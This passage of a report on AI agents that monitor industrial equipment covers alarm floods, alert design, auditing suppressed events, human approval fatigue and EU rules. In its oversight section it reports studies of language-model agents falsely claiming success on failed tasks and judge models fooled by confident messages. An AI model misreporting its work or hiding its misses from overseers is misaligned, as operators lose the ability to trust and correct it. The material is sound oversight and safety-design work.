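| One Chinese power-station unit | 2014 | 119 | 342 |
| Large cruise ship | 2025 | 17.5 | 4,691, the highest on any ship studied |

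Every row but the last is historical, and the rows are not strictly comparable. The power-station figure covers a whole unit, regardless of how many people shared the work. Reising and Montgomery warn that companies mostly supplied data from their better consoles. Even so, only about a third of those consoles averaged less than one alarm every ten minutes. In Japan, 15 of the 29 plants exceeded the limit.

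People are poor at estimating how many alarms they receive. Engineering officers on the cruise ship guessed 22 an hour, when the real figure was 105. Designers should therefore count alarms from the log instead of asking operators. The choice of benchmark also matters. According to Professional Mariner, fewer than half of the ships had under 30 alarms an hour, a benchmark five times EEMUA's average for a control room.

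If a console already exceeds the alarm limit before the agent is installed, someone has to remove other alarms to make room for the agent's messages. In the example plant with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, sending all 24 daily false alerts to one operator would use up a sixth of that operator's daily limit of 144 alarms.

For technicians, the time spent checking a machine matters more than the time spent reading a message. At half an hour per check, the same plant's alerts would take about 12 hours of work a day. A false-positive rate of 0.01% would reduce that to about an hour and a half. A plant can set the limit for technicians in the same way, by dividing the hours it can spare by the length of a typical check.

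### Rationalization

Rationalization is a review in which a team decides whether each alarm should exist and records the reasons. The team has to identify each alarm's cause, the consequence if nobody responds, the response and the time available. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* requires the alarm limit to leave enough time for the response. For example, if the remedy takes three minutes, an alarm that sounds two minutes before a plant stop is too late.

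| Proposed alarm | Cause | Consequence | Response | Time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cooling-water flow | Failed pump or blocked filter | The plant stops | Start the standby pump | 7 minutes | Keep as an alarm |
| High bearing vibration | Worn bearing | The pump fails | Inspect it and plan a repair | Weeks | Send to maintenance as an alert |
| Standby pump not running | Nobody needs it | None | None | – | Delete |

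Many existing alarms would fail this test. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) cites a 1983 study in which only 7% of alarms led an operator to act. That figure is old, but it explains why the review can remove so many alarms.

Reviewing every alarm takes a lot of staff time. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests starting with the few alarms that sound most often, and reviewing the full list if that isn't enough or if too many alarms have a high priority. The usual target is for about 80% of alarms to be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. The team can estimate the benefit in advance by replaying the past month's alarms with the proposed changes.

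On the ships, the ten most frequent alarms made up an average of 39% of each ship's total. On one cruise ship, engineers worked through the top ten with the crew, correcting valve installations, replacing faulty sensors and tuning existing systems. This cut the total number of alarms by 21% in the first week and by almost half over six months. A plant that is considering an AI agent to reduce its alarms should fix its most frequent alarms first, because doing so is cheap and the agent will otherwise have to interpret readings from the same faulty sensors.

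### Reviewing alerts that the agent invents

A rationalization team can review 1,942 alarms because someone configured each one in advance, but a background agent writes its messages as it runs. For example, it might report that a pump's vibration is rising while its motor current falls, a combination no engineer has considered. Reviewing each message before it goes out would take as long as doing the agent's job by hand.

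The team can instead review types of alert. For example, for "bearing wear on a pump with a standby", the team would approve the possible causes, the consequence, the permitted responses, the recipient and the usual time to failure. The agent chooses the type and fills in the machine, the readings and the dates. Software outside the language model then checks that all four answers are present and that the response is on the approved list.

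*Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026) tested something similar for a modular process plant. GPT-4o-mini wrote explanations for operators using only a structured database of faults, equipment and required actions. The researchers found no invented equipment or failure modes. Their check was qualitative and did not involve faults developing in a running plant, so it mainly supports the idea that a model given narrow inputs can stick to them.

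A new kind of fault won't match any approved type, and finding such faults is one of the main reasons to have the agent. A finding that fits no type should go to the analyst's list as an observation, with the readings but no recommended action. If the readings suggest that the process could stop within minutes, the operator should get them immediately, with a note that no procedure covers the case. If the same observation repeatedly turns out to be a real problem, the team can add a type for it.

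### Shelving, suppression and duplicates

Shelving lets an operator hide a troublesome alarm for a limited time, after which it returns automatically. The time limit is essential. During one cruise ship's departure, Lloyd's Register observed 42 alarms while the system recorded 106. Some of the alarms it didn't observe had sounded at the same time as others, and the rest had been silenced by the watchkeeper but never acknowledged, which stopped them from sounding again.

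A technician should be able to shelve an agent's vibration alert in the same way, for example until Thursday, when someone will fix a loose cable on the pump's sensor. The shelving should cover only the loose cable, because shelving every alert for the pump would leave a real bearing fault on Wednesday unreported. The agent should bring the alert back early if the evidence changes, for example if a second sensor starts to show the same vibration.

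State-based suppression hides alarms that have no meaning in the current operating state, such as a low-flow alarm on a compressor that is switched off. Engineers have to define the states and test the logic in advance. An agent can propose new rules from the alarm log, but an engineer should approve each one before it takes effect.

Duplicate alerts are easier to handle. If an open alert already covers the same fault on the same machine, the agent should update it instead of sending another. It should notify people again only when new information would change what they do, such as when the estimated time to failure drops from weeks to days.

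During an alarm flood, grouping alarms by a common cause reduces the number of alerts the most, but it also requires the most judgement. A language model might try to group them from the alarm texts alone. *LMT* (2026) examined 97 alarms from one week on a production machine and found that the wording contains useful clues but rarely shows which of two related alarms influenced the other. For example, "low cooling flow" and "high oil temperature" are clearly related, but to work out which influenced the other, an agent also needs the order of events and a diagram of how the equipment connects.

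### A flood of 60 alarms

Suppose the cooling-water pump seizes at 02:00 and sets off 60 alarms in two minutes. An operator who spends 26 seconds on each alarm would need 26 minutes to work through them. The plant will stop in about seven minutes, and starting the standby pump takes three.

| Step | Alarms removed from the list | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Merge repeats of the same alarm | 18 | 42 |
| Hide alarms from equipment that has shut down as intended | 7 | 35 |
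| Group alarms on equipment that depends on the cooling water | 35 into one message | 1 |

The operator sees the alert "Cooling-water pump A has stopped. Start pump B by 02:04" and starts pump B in time. The flow recovers, and the agent closes the alert.

But one of the 35 alarms was for a low oil level in a compressor. The compressor's oil cooler uses the same water, so the plant diagram links it to the pump, and the alarm arrived within the same two minutes. A loss of cooling would heat the oil but wouldn't lower its level. The oil is leaking, and the agent has closed the only alarm about it. The compressor then runs until its own protection stops it or its bearings fail.

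Coincidences like this are common. If unrelated alarms arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* per minute, the chance that at least one falls within a window of *t* minutes is

1 − *e*^(−*λt*).

At the guideline rate of one alarm every ten minutes, the chance of at least one stray alarm falling within the window is 18% for a two-minute window and 63% for a ten-minute window. At the average Reising and Montgomery measured, 2.3 alarms every ten minutes, the chances are 37% and 90%. Most of these stray alarms will be unimportant, but an agent that groups alarms by time alone will regularly hide some that matter.

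The agent should therefore add an alarm to a group only if the suspected cause would move that reading in the observed direction at about the observed time. With that test, the message covers 34 alarms and lists the oil level separately as unexplained. High-priority alarms should always keep their own line. Once the standby pump is running, the agent should also check that every alarm in the group clears when it should. If the oil alarm had been grouped by mistake, it would still be on after the water flow recovered, giving the agent a second chance to notice the leak.

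*How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?*, published in Chemical Processing, describes a test in which 11 operators from a Canadian ethylene plant handled a compressor trip on a simulator. During each run, a valve stayed open although the display showed it as closed. The operators received about 250 alarms with the ordinary alarm system and about five with state-based alarms.

The operators found the work much less demanding with five alarms, but the plant flared (burned off) about the same amount of gas. The researchers measured flaring only until the operator found the faulty valve, so the result suggests that removing 245 alarms did not help much with finding it. The article's closing claim of 35–70% reductions in response time, workload and flaring is for the combined effect of fewer alarms and a separate automation system, which did reduce flaring. The operators also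 knew in advance that a valve would fail, whereas in a real alarm flood nobody would have told them to look for a second fault.

### Suppliers' claims about fewer alarms

The ethylene test used conventional logic that engineers had prepared. The benefits promised for language models, such as those for Emerson's Ovation agent, have rarely been measured. That agent adds its summaries to the existing alarm display, so an operator in the example would receive a summary as well as the 60 alarms. The summary may well help, but it does not lower the alarm rate. Any cut in nuisance alarms depends on engineers reviewing the changes that the agent proposes.

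A large cut in alarms can still leave operators with too many. Emerson reports that Romania's largest refinery used ordinary alarm management to go from more than two million alarms a month to under 50,000. It used performance dashboards and changed alarm limits, priorities and suppression. But 50,000 a month is still about 12 every ten minutes across the refinery, which meets the guideline only if at least 12 operators share them evenly. The count also doesn't show whether the changes suppressed any alarms that operators needed.

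A buyer should ask for three numbers from the same period: alarms per operator, the time operators took to find the right cause, and the number of real faults that a summary left out or assigned to the wrong group. A supplier can reduce alarms per operator simply by hiding more alarms.

### What a useful alert contains

Here is a poor alert about the worn bearing:

> CRITICAL: Anomaly detected on cooling-water pump A. AI analysis indicates imminent bearing failure due to poor lubrication (confidence 94%). Please investigate as soon as possible.

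It sounds urgent but gives no deadline. "Imminent" has no support in the readings, and the poor lubrication comes from a work order that is fourteen months old. The technician can't tell what the agent measured or what to do first. A better version would be:

> Check the outer bearing on cooling-water pump A during the day shift. Vibration at the outer-ring frequency has risen from 0.3 to 0.9 mm/s since 02:00 on Tuesday, although speed and load have not changed. Flow, pressure and bearing temperature are normal. The probable cause is wear of the outer ring, but a loose sensor or cable could also explain the reading. Technicians confirmed 9 of the last 20 alerts of this kind. The bearing probably has weeks left. The last similar bearing ran for five more weeks, but that is only one case. Take a hand-held vibration reading on the housing, then check the grease. If the hand-held reading is normal,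 the bearing is probably sound and the sensor needs attention.

The technician learns what changed, when the change began, what the evidence is, and how long the bearing may last. The record of 9 in 20 replaces a percentage that the model made up, and it prepares the technician for the fair chance that the trip will be wasted.

Naming the rival causes can prevent an incomplete repair. A technician who reads only "poor lubrication" may grease the bearing, see the vibration drop for a while and close the job, although the ring is still damaged. The next check should be the one that best separates the possible causes. Here that is a hand-held reading, which distinguishes a damaged bearing from a faulty sensor in a few minutes, rather than the grease check, which doesn't distinguish them.

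The last line describes what would prove the agent wrong. Without it, a technician who finds nothing may be unsure whether to close the alert or keep looking. HPOG's human factors guidance, *Alarm handling*, adds that operators need to know when the situation has returned to normal. For the bearing, the agent could say that it will close the alert once vibration has stayed below 0.4 mm/s for a day after the repair.

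An operator with seven minutes to act can't read every detail, so the control-room message about the cooling water needs only the change, the action, the deadline and a way to check that the action worked: "Cooling-water flow has halved since 02:00. Start pump B by 02:04. If flow has not recovered within a minute, check the filter." The message can link to the rest. Engineers should write and approve such messages in advance, because there is no time to correct a bad one.

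### Convincing explanations of wrong verdicts

An alert can contain every item on this list and still be wrong. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) used 260 simulated incidents to test how well software can check a language model's explanations. Conventional detectors first decided whether an odd reading came from the process, a faulty instrument or corrupted data, and were right in 90% of cases. Four language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then explained the verdicts in a few sentences.

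The software automatically checked each explanation against six rules. Four required the explanation to name the cause the detectors had identified, not assert a different cause, use only numbers from the supplied facts and recommend a check approved for the identified cause. The other two covered format and length. If an explanation failed or the model didn't respond, the software substituted a fixed template. This substitution took at most 10.3 seconds when the model's server was down.

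The explanations passed 1,296 times out of 1,300. That count includes the 26 incidents in which the detectors identified the wrong cause, and every accepted explanation for those incidents repeated it. A better model would not solve this problem, because the rules reject any explanation that gives a different cause from the detectors'.

Letting the models decide would be worse. When Klymenko gave them the detectors' evidence without the verdict, they identified the right cause in only 47–59% of incidents. Their disagreement with the detectors didn't help identify wrong verdicts either. The most accurate model disagreed 98 times, and the detectors were wrong in 9 of those cases (about 9%), compared with 10% of all incidents. Larger models might do better, although in this test the one with 32 billion parameters was no more accurate than the one with 3 billion.

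The rules also miss subtler errors. Klymenko rated 50 accepted explanations and judged four unfaithful to the evidence. Two others gave 40 seconds as the time a sensor had been stuck, but that was how long the detectors took to reach a decision. The number appeared in the facts, so the rule accepted it.

Other explanations were accurate but useless. The smallest model included a measurement in 14% of its explanations, and the rest mostly restated what the cause means. The largest model included one in 65%, but took about 15 seconds per explanation instead of a quarter of a second. That delay is fine for a worn bearing but risky during a loss of cooling, so urgent alerts should be sent with the template first and the explanation added later.

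A plant could require every explanation to name at least one rival cause and a check that would tell it apart from the stated cause. This would give the reader a way to discover the 26 wrong verdicts, though it would not correct them. Klymenko did not test operators, so nobody knows how many of those verdicts a person would have rejected with or without the explanation.

The closest evidence from people comes from experiments by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, in which participants ignored far fewer alarms when they could check the underlying data. They could judge that data for themselves, whereas an explanation already includes a judgement. It therefore seems safer to put the vibration trend at the top of the pump alert and the suspected cause below it, so that the technician looks at the readings before reading the agent's interpretation.

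## Keeping human oversight of the agent meaningful

A technician who sees the vibration trend beside the agent's diagnosis can notice that the diagnosis is wrong, but can't notice a fault that the agent dismissed without sending an alert. Overseeing the agent is therefore a different job from using it to oversee the cooling-water pump, and a plant can look after its pumps well for years without anyone checking what the agent left out.

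Both jobs require the same five things, in different forms.

| What a person needs | To oversee the pump through the agent | To oversee the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to act before the bearing fails | Scheduled hours to review its decisions, even in quiet weeks |
| Independent information | A hand-held reading, or a sensor the agent doesn't use | Raw trends, records of what it suppressed, and technicians' findings |
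| Competence | The ability to interpret vibration | The ability to diagnose a fault without it, and knowledge of its usual errors |
| Authority | The right to refuse a work order or stop the pump | The right to change its thresholds or switch it off |
| A real chance of noticing an error | An alert with evidence that could contradict it | A sample that includes events it withheld |

An analyst can check the agent's verdict without noticing that the check isn't independent. If the agent relied on a loose sensor, a graph from that sensor will agree with the verdict even if the verdict is wrong. Taking a hand-held reading requires a walk to the pump, but it can reveal the error.

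### How oversight becomes empty

Alert fatigue sets in when an agent is wrong too often, but people also become complacent and stop checking an agent that is nearly always right. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't remove it.

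A more precise agent can reduce alert fatigue but increase complacency. Technicians will doubt every alert if only 1.9% are correct, but if 98% are correct, they will see only one wrong alert in 50. After 49 correct alerts, few will take a hand-held reading before they order a new bearing.

Operators' loss of skill takes longer to show. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Those failures tend to come in unusual conditions, which demand more skill than routine operation, but people who rarely do the work by hand lose that skill. Bainbridge also pointed out that the operators of her day had learned on manually controlled plants, and that their successors would not have that experience.

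The same could happen to vibration analysts. Those who can correct an agent today learned by examining thousands of ordinary bearing faults, which are the cases an agent takes over first. This risk is inferred rather than measured, and CISA and ASD's ACSC, which raised the same concern in December 2025, gave no data on how fast skills fade. They also warned that operators may miss safety-critical information if the AI misses it.

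Oversight also stops being meaningful when people treat the agent's silence as proof that the machines are healthy. A reassuring message isn't proof either, because language-model agents sometimes report work they haven't done.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In the airline and retail tasks, the agents claimed success in 45% and 47% of the cases in which they had failed, for example by confirming a refund that did not exist in the database. In telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the figure was 3%. Advani cautions that more settings of this kind would be needed to establish that the checking made the difference. None of the tasks involved industrial equipment, but a monitoring agent makes the same kind of claim when it reports "all 500 machines checked, work order filed".

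A second language model is a poor way to check such claims. The study tested five models as judges, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even with a full description of the task. They tended to mark a claim as true when the agent's closing message sounded confident. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. A plant can more easily use ordinary software to check whether the work order exists in the maintenance database.

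### How often people approve an agent's requests

Most data on how people respond to agents' requests come from programming, where an agent may ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. It reports that users approved 97% of the requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

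Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't paying attention. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 143 times (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for this loss of attention.

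The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People stopped six that it allowed, so adding human approval to the check would have raised the total to only 943. Neither the check nor the people stopped the remaining 110.

These results probably understate how much human approval would achieve in a plant. Anthropic was promoting the automatic check, and the testers worked in an environment where a mistake would do no damage. A dangerous command may also be recognizable from its text alone, whereas the danger of starting a pump depends on whether a technician has taken it apart. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

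Even so, a plant would be unwise to expect much better results without testing its own staff. If an agent makes 40 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, a dangerous request arrives about every 25 days, among about a thousand that deserve approval. Operators who performed like the testers would approve six out of seven of the dangerous requests.

People also set the agent to skip approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the agent's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The equivalent in a plant might be a supervisor selecting a whole page of draft work orders and approving them with one click.

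The response to plans suggests a better design, which is to ask people to approve a whole plan at once. The 39% shows that users were willing to disagree, although it doesn't measure how many errors they caught, because they may reject a plan simply because they want something else. The pump agent could submit one plan to run pump B from six o'clock, isolate pump A and replace its outer bearing on Thursday. A maintenance planner would have more reason to think about that plan than about four separate requests.

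Another approach is to let the agent work without asking, but allow people to correct its steps. LangChain's *UX for Agents, Part 2* calls this having a human "on the loop". A person can see every step, pause the agent, correct a mistake and let it continue from there. If the pump agent had compared the vibration with the wrong earlier bearing, an analyst could correct that step and rerun the diagnosis. The idea comes from office software, where users can look in when they like. A plant agent may run overnight with nobody checking it until morning, so this approach suits draft diagnoses better than control actions.

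### Who decides what the overseers see

An agent that filters alerts to spare people's attention also determines which of its mistakes they can discover. Technicians record whether the alerts they received were correct, so the plant can calculate the agent's precision. If the agent wrongly dismisses every early fault on one type of pump, those records won't include the missed faults, and the agent can seem accurate until a pump fails.

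Supporters of filtering can fairly reply that nobody was overseeing the unfiltered alarms either. Operators at the power-station unit with 119 alarms every ten minutes did not consider each one. On the cruise ship, watchkeepers silenced alarms that they never acknowledged. An alarm that appears on a screen for two seconds among dozens of others is technically visible, but operators are unlikely to notice it.

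Suppose a plant's detectors produce 1,000 events a day, ten of them from real faults, and an analyst has time to examine 50.

| | Events examined | Real faults found per day |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, events chosen at random | 50 | 0.5 |
| No filter, analyst five times better than random | 50 | 2.5 |
| Agent forwards 40 events, including eight real faults | 40 | 8 |

The filter finds more than three times as many faults as the skilled analyst alone, and it leaves time for ten more examinations.

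But the reply doesn't hold for the two faults that the agent suppresses. If a worn bearing produces one event a day for 30 days, an analyst who examines 50 of 1,000 events at random each day has a 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79% chance of seeing at least one of the bearing's events. If the agent wrongly suppresses those events every day, the chance is zero, however long the wear continues. Randomly checking unfiltered alarms is a very inefficient way to find faults, but luck partly determines which ones it misses, whereas a filter can miss the same kind of fault every time.

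The reply is also stronger when the agent screens readings that nobody was monitoring, such as the 92% of the power station's variables without an alarm, because operators lose nothing if those readings are suppressed. If the agent hides alarms that operators used to see, they lose a chance to discover a problem. A plant should therefore require much better evidence to let an agent hide an existing alarm than to let it ignore a new signal. It should also use some of the time it saves to check what the agent discards.

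### Auditing suppressed events

The audit starts with a log of everything the agent withheld, delayed or merged. Software outside the language model should write this log and record the time, the readings, the reason for the suppression, and the version of the model and thresholds in use. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging an AI system's inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from any person's or machine's. An investigator can then see whether the agent or an operator closed an alarm.

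Storing the full log costs little, but reviewers can read only a sample of it. In the earlier two-stage example, the trigger passed about 1,500 healthy checks a day to the language model, which dismissed nine in ten. That is about 1,350 suppressed events a day, or almost half a million a year.

If a share *p* of suppressed events should have reached someone, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a sample of 300, this chance falls to 5% when

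*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If reviewers examine 300 suppressed events and find none that the agent wrongly suppressed, the plant can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. When reviewers find no errors, this limit is roughly 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of events reviewed, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 events. If they find one error among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and if they find three, to about 2.6%. At five minutes per event, 300 reviews take 25 hours, or 50 minutes a day for a month.

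The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that reviewers recognize every error. If they recognize only 70%, the limit when they find no errors is about 1.4% instead of 1%. Three hundred events from one noisy sensor provide far less information than 300 from different machines. Reviewers are less likely to defer to the agent if the sample mixes suppressed events with forwarded ones and leaves out the agent's verdicts.

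Whether 1% is good enough depends on how common real problems are. Suppose a tenth of all events deserve attention and the agent suppresses 90% of events. With an error rate below 1%, it hides fewer than about one in ten of the events that matter. That is a useful finding for ordinary condition monitoring alarms.

Auditing a random sample of suppressed alerts reveals almost nothing about whether the agent misses rare faults. In the example plant, a new fault develops every two days. If the agent suppressed every one, and the log counted each fault once, an average of only 0.5 of its 1,350 daily suppressions would be wrong, or about 0.04%. A random sample of 300 suppressions would contain none of these errors about 90% of the time, so an agent that missed every fault would usually pass the audit.

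For rare faults, it is better to search the log for related events that the agent suppressed whenever a machine breaks down or a technician finds damage during planned work. If the plant traces 60 faults this way and finds that the agent suppressed none, it can be 95% confident that the agent suppresses less than about 5% of such faults. At one fault every two days, finding 60 faults takes four months. This method covers only faults that someone eventually discovers, so the plant should also examine some suppressed events, such as those with high anomaly scores or those on machines whose failure could injure someone.

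A daily count of the events the agent forwards is easy to add. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest using statistical limits to detect unusual outputs from a predictive maintenance system. If the agent normally forwards 150 events a day and one day forwards 20, the owner should find out why before assuming that the plant had fewer problems.

### Keeping people able to disagree

Workers need direct access to raw trends, without asking the agent to retrieve or summarize them. A technician who opens a pump's vibration history can see a rise that the agent dismissed. This access requires software and training, but mostly it takes workers' time, because a trend display only helps if someone looks at it. A plant can make this routine by requiring a check of the trend before anyone approves a bearing replacement.

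Planted test alerts measure whether people notice mistakes. The method is adapted from Anthropic's experiment, in which one request among many was wrong. For example, a draft work order might give bearing wear as the cause although the attached trend is flat, or propose starting a pump that the permit system lists as isolated. The worker passes the test by rejecting the draft or asking for more evidence. As soon as the worker responds, the software reveals the test and cancels the job.

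Each test uses some of the worker attention that the plant is trying to protect and adds a wrong message to the agent's own. Workers may also dismiss a real alert as a test. They should know that tests occur, though not when, and the plant should never send one during a process upset or let one lead to a real control action. A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of how often workers miss errors. If they catch all of 20 planted errors, the plant can be 95% confident only that they miss fewer than about 14%.

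"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that operators lose skills they don't use, so analysts need regular practice at diagnosing faults themselves. In one case in ten, the agent could hide its verdict until an analyst has written down a diagnosis. This might add half an hour per case, but it keeps the analyst's skills in use and provides a second opinion that the agent hasn't influenced. The practice cases should include ordinary faults, because new analysts learn from them, and recorded or simulated examples of rare faults. Where delaying a live case would be dangerous, analysts should practice on old cases instead.

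A plant could also run for one shift every few months with the agent's messages switched off. Software would still record the agent's findings, and a supervisor would tell technicians about any urgent faults. This would show, at a convenient time, whether technicians can still decide which machines to inspect without the agent. CISA and ASD's ACSC make the related argument that involving people in decisions keeps them trained for an emergency.

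### A heartbeat and an owner with an off switch

A heartbeat is a regular signal that shows a program is running, like the file that Doberman keeps updating. A basic heartbeat would still look normal if a sensor had been sending the same value since midnight or the messaging service had failed. The agent's heartbeat should therefore include the age of the newest reading from each machine and the time of the last test message that reached its destination.

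Ordinary software can add this to the morning list: "The agent checked 497 of 500 machines overnight. Cooling-water pumps A and B and compressor 2 have sent no data since 23:10." An analyst who reads this knows that a lack of alerts is informative only for the 497 machines the agent checked. The interval between heartbeats should depend on how quickly the fault develops. If operators rely on the agent to warn them of a cooling loss that stops the plant in seven minutes, they need to know within a minute or two that the agent has failed. For slow wear, an hourly signal is enough. Heartbeat monitoring will occasionally raise an alarm about a network fault that affects no machine.

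One named person, such as the reliability engineer, should own the agent, read the audits and approve changes to its thresholds. The shift supervisor also needs the power to switch the agent off, because it may start flooding the control room with alerts at two in the morning. The owner's performance review should not depend only on the number of alerts.

The plant must also plan for switching the agent off. Any alarms it was suppressing will come back at once, and staff who have stopped doing manual rounds will have to resume them. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to set thresholds in advance for returning to non-AI systems, to include the failure or bypass of the AI in their incident plans, and to specify in contracts when the operator can disable AI features. For example, a plant might switch off only the agent's alarm suppression if an audit finds two wrongly suppressed faults in a month.

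### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Suppliers must design each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies how many errors an overseer should be able to catch, so a plant could give trained staff a stop button but no way to learn what the agent suppressed.

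Many monitoring agents will fall outside these rules. The main test is whether the agent is a "safety component". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act that entered into force in July, redefines this term. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only for non-safety aspects of matters such as user assistance, performance optimization or quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

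The amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026.

| Use of the agent | When it can be high-risk | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | If it is a safety component in managing or operating the supply | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products such as lifts or pressure equipment | If it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party assessment | 2 August 2028 |
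| Machinery | If it is a safety component, but with duties set through machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |

An agent that monitors a power station's cooling-water pump could fall under the first row, but the same agent in a chemical works could not, because chemical production is not on the list. The agent in the chemical works might still count as a safety component of a regulated product. The European Union removed Article 14's direct application to machinery and told the European Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery regulation.

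In its draft examples, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* does not treat a predictive maintenance system as a safety component if the system is one of several precautions and the infrastructure can run safely without it. The same reasoning applies to a system that warns a grid control centre of a likely outage, because the operators decide what to do and a false warning doesn't cause an outage. But an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is a safety component. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the route to high-risk status for infrastructure as narrow.

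On this reading, an agent that only adds messages about worn bearings is unlikely to be high-risk. An agent that suppresses alarms is harder to classify, because the Commission's example covers a false warning, but a filter can also hide a true one. If operators used the hidden alarm to protect people, or the plant has ended its manual rounds because of the agent, it is difficult to argue that the plant would be equally safe without the agent. The owner should therefore review the classification whenever the agent gains the power to suppress something or replaces another safeguard.

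The draft examples may change. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May and planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The draft is not binding. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that one harmonized standard on quality management came out that month and the rest were still in development.

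If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the new duties generally apply only once its design changes significantly. Replacing an agent's language model might count as such a change. Suppliers replace models often, so a buyer should ask in advance who would be responsible for compliance after an upgrade.

### What the American and Australian guidance adds

The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC is voluntary, but it applies to industrial AI whether or not European law treats that AI as high-risk. It states that "humans are responsible for functional safety". It recommends particular caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can grow before an operator notices it. It also suggests building in points where a person must intervene.

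The guidance also tells owners to compare the number of false positives they expect with the base rate of real events. This calculation gave the example plant's precision of 1.9%, and it is worth requesting from any supplier that quotes only an accuracy figure. The guidance is more cautious about explanations than much of the marketing. It encourages operators to ask for clear records of how an AI system reached its output, but describes it as an open question whether current tools for explaining AI models are adequate for industrial plants.

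The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the plant's control network without giving the AI lasting access to that network. Besides improving security, this may make oversight easier, because the operators' displays and controls keep working when someone disconnects the agent.

### When equipment data reveal how people work

Monitoring a pump often means monitoring the people who run it, too. A vibration record can show that one shift starts the pump against a closed valve. Alert logs show who responded within two minutes and who took twenty. Several of the remedies above, such as planted alerts and approval records, make the monitoring of workers more intrusive because they measure individuals directly.

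The AI Act lists systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk, and the rules for them are due to apply from 2 December 2027. An agent that monitors bearings could therefore fall outside these rules until a manager uses it to rank technicians. A commentator quoted in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* warns that a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles individuals. The Act also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in its summary of the draft guidelines that inferring workers' emotions is prohibited, although the Act makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

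Using these measurements to judge or discipline technicians would also make oversight worse, even as the measurements improved. If managers judge technicians by how quickly they acknowledge alerts, technicians will acknowledge them before reading them. If a failed test leads to discipline, technicians will reject anything that looks unusual, including some correct alerts.

Managers need to know whether a shift has too many alerts, and an investigator may need to know who approved a particular action. A plant can report response times by team and give individual test results only to the worker and a trainer. It can keep names in the full log for investigations and record everyone who opens it. Workers' representatives should agree to these limits before the agent starts, because a technician who suspects that the agent is there to watch people has a good reason not to tell it what really happened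 with the equipment.

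## Testing the agent before launch and maintaining it afterwards

A trial that moves the agent a little closer to real work at each stage can reveal most problems before the plant starts using it, when mistakes do less harm, whereas an audit of suppressed events can reveal a bad agent only afterwards.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of healthy data | How many false alerts to expect | Whether the agent detects anything | Technicians couldn't check that many alerts |
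| Replay of past faults | Whether it detects known faults, and how early | Whether it detects new kinds of fault | It misses a fault that existing alarms caught in time |
| Injected faults | How faint a fault it can detect | Whether real faults look the same | It misses a fault that could stop the plant |
| Shadow mode | How it copes with live data, including gaps and outages | How workers respond | It exceeds the false-alert limit, or people find a serious fault that it missed |
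| Release to one crew | Whether workers act on alerts, and how fast | Whether other crews would do the same | Responses to correct alerts slow down, or inspections crowd out other work |
| Wider release | The total load, and performance in unusual conditions | How the plant would have done without it | A new crew or machine type breaks any of the earlier limits |

Engineers should write down the limits before they see any results, because the people who built the agent usually decide whether it is ready. Wu (2026) did this in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* for an observer that checks the reports other language-model agents send to a user, looking for errors that those agents have turned into plausible text. The setting is closer to an office than an industrial plant, but few studies describe a launch in such detail.

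### From recordings to a live crew

The healthy recordings should include start-ups, shutdowns and different seasons, and come from machines whose condition someone has confirmed. Checking 500 machines every half hour for a month means 720,000 checks. Calling a language model for every check would cost about $580 with the light model priced earlier or $6,500 with Gemini 4, which is affordable for a single test. The refrigerator agent that Narisetty and colleagues studied would have failed this test because it raised 11 false alerts in 41 polls.

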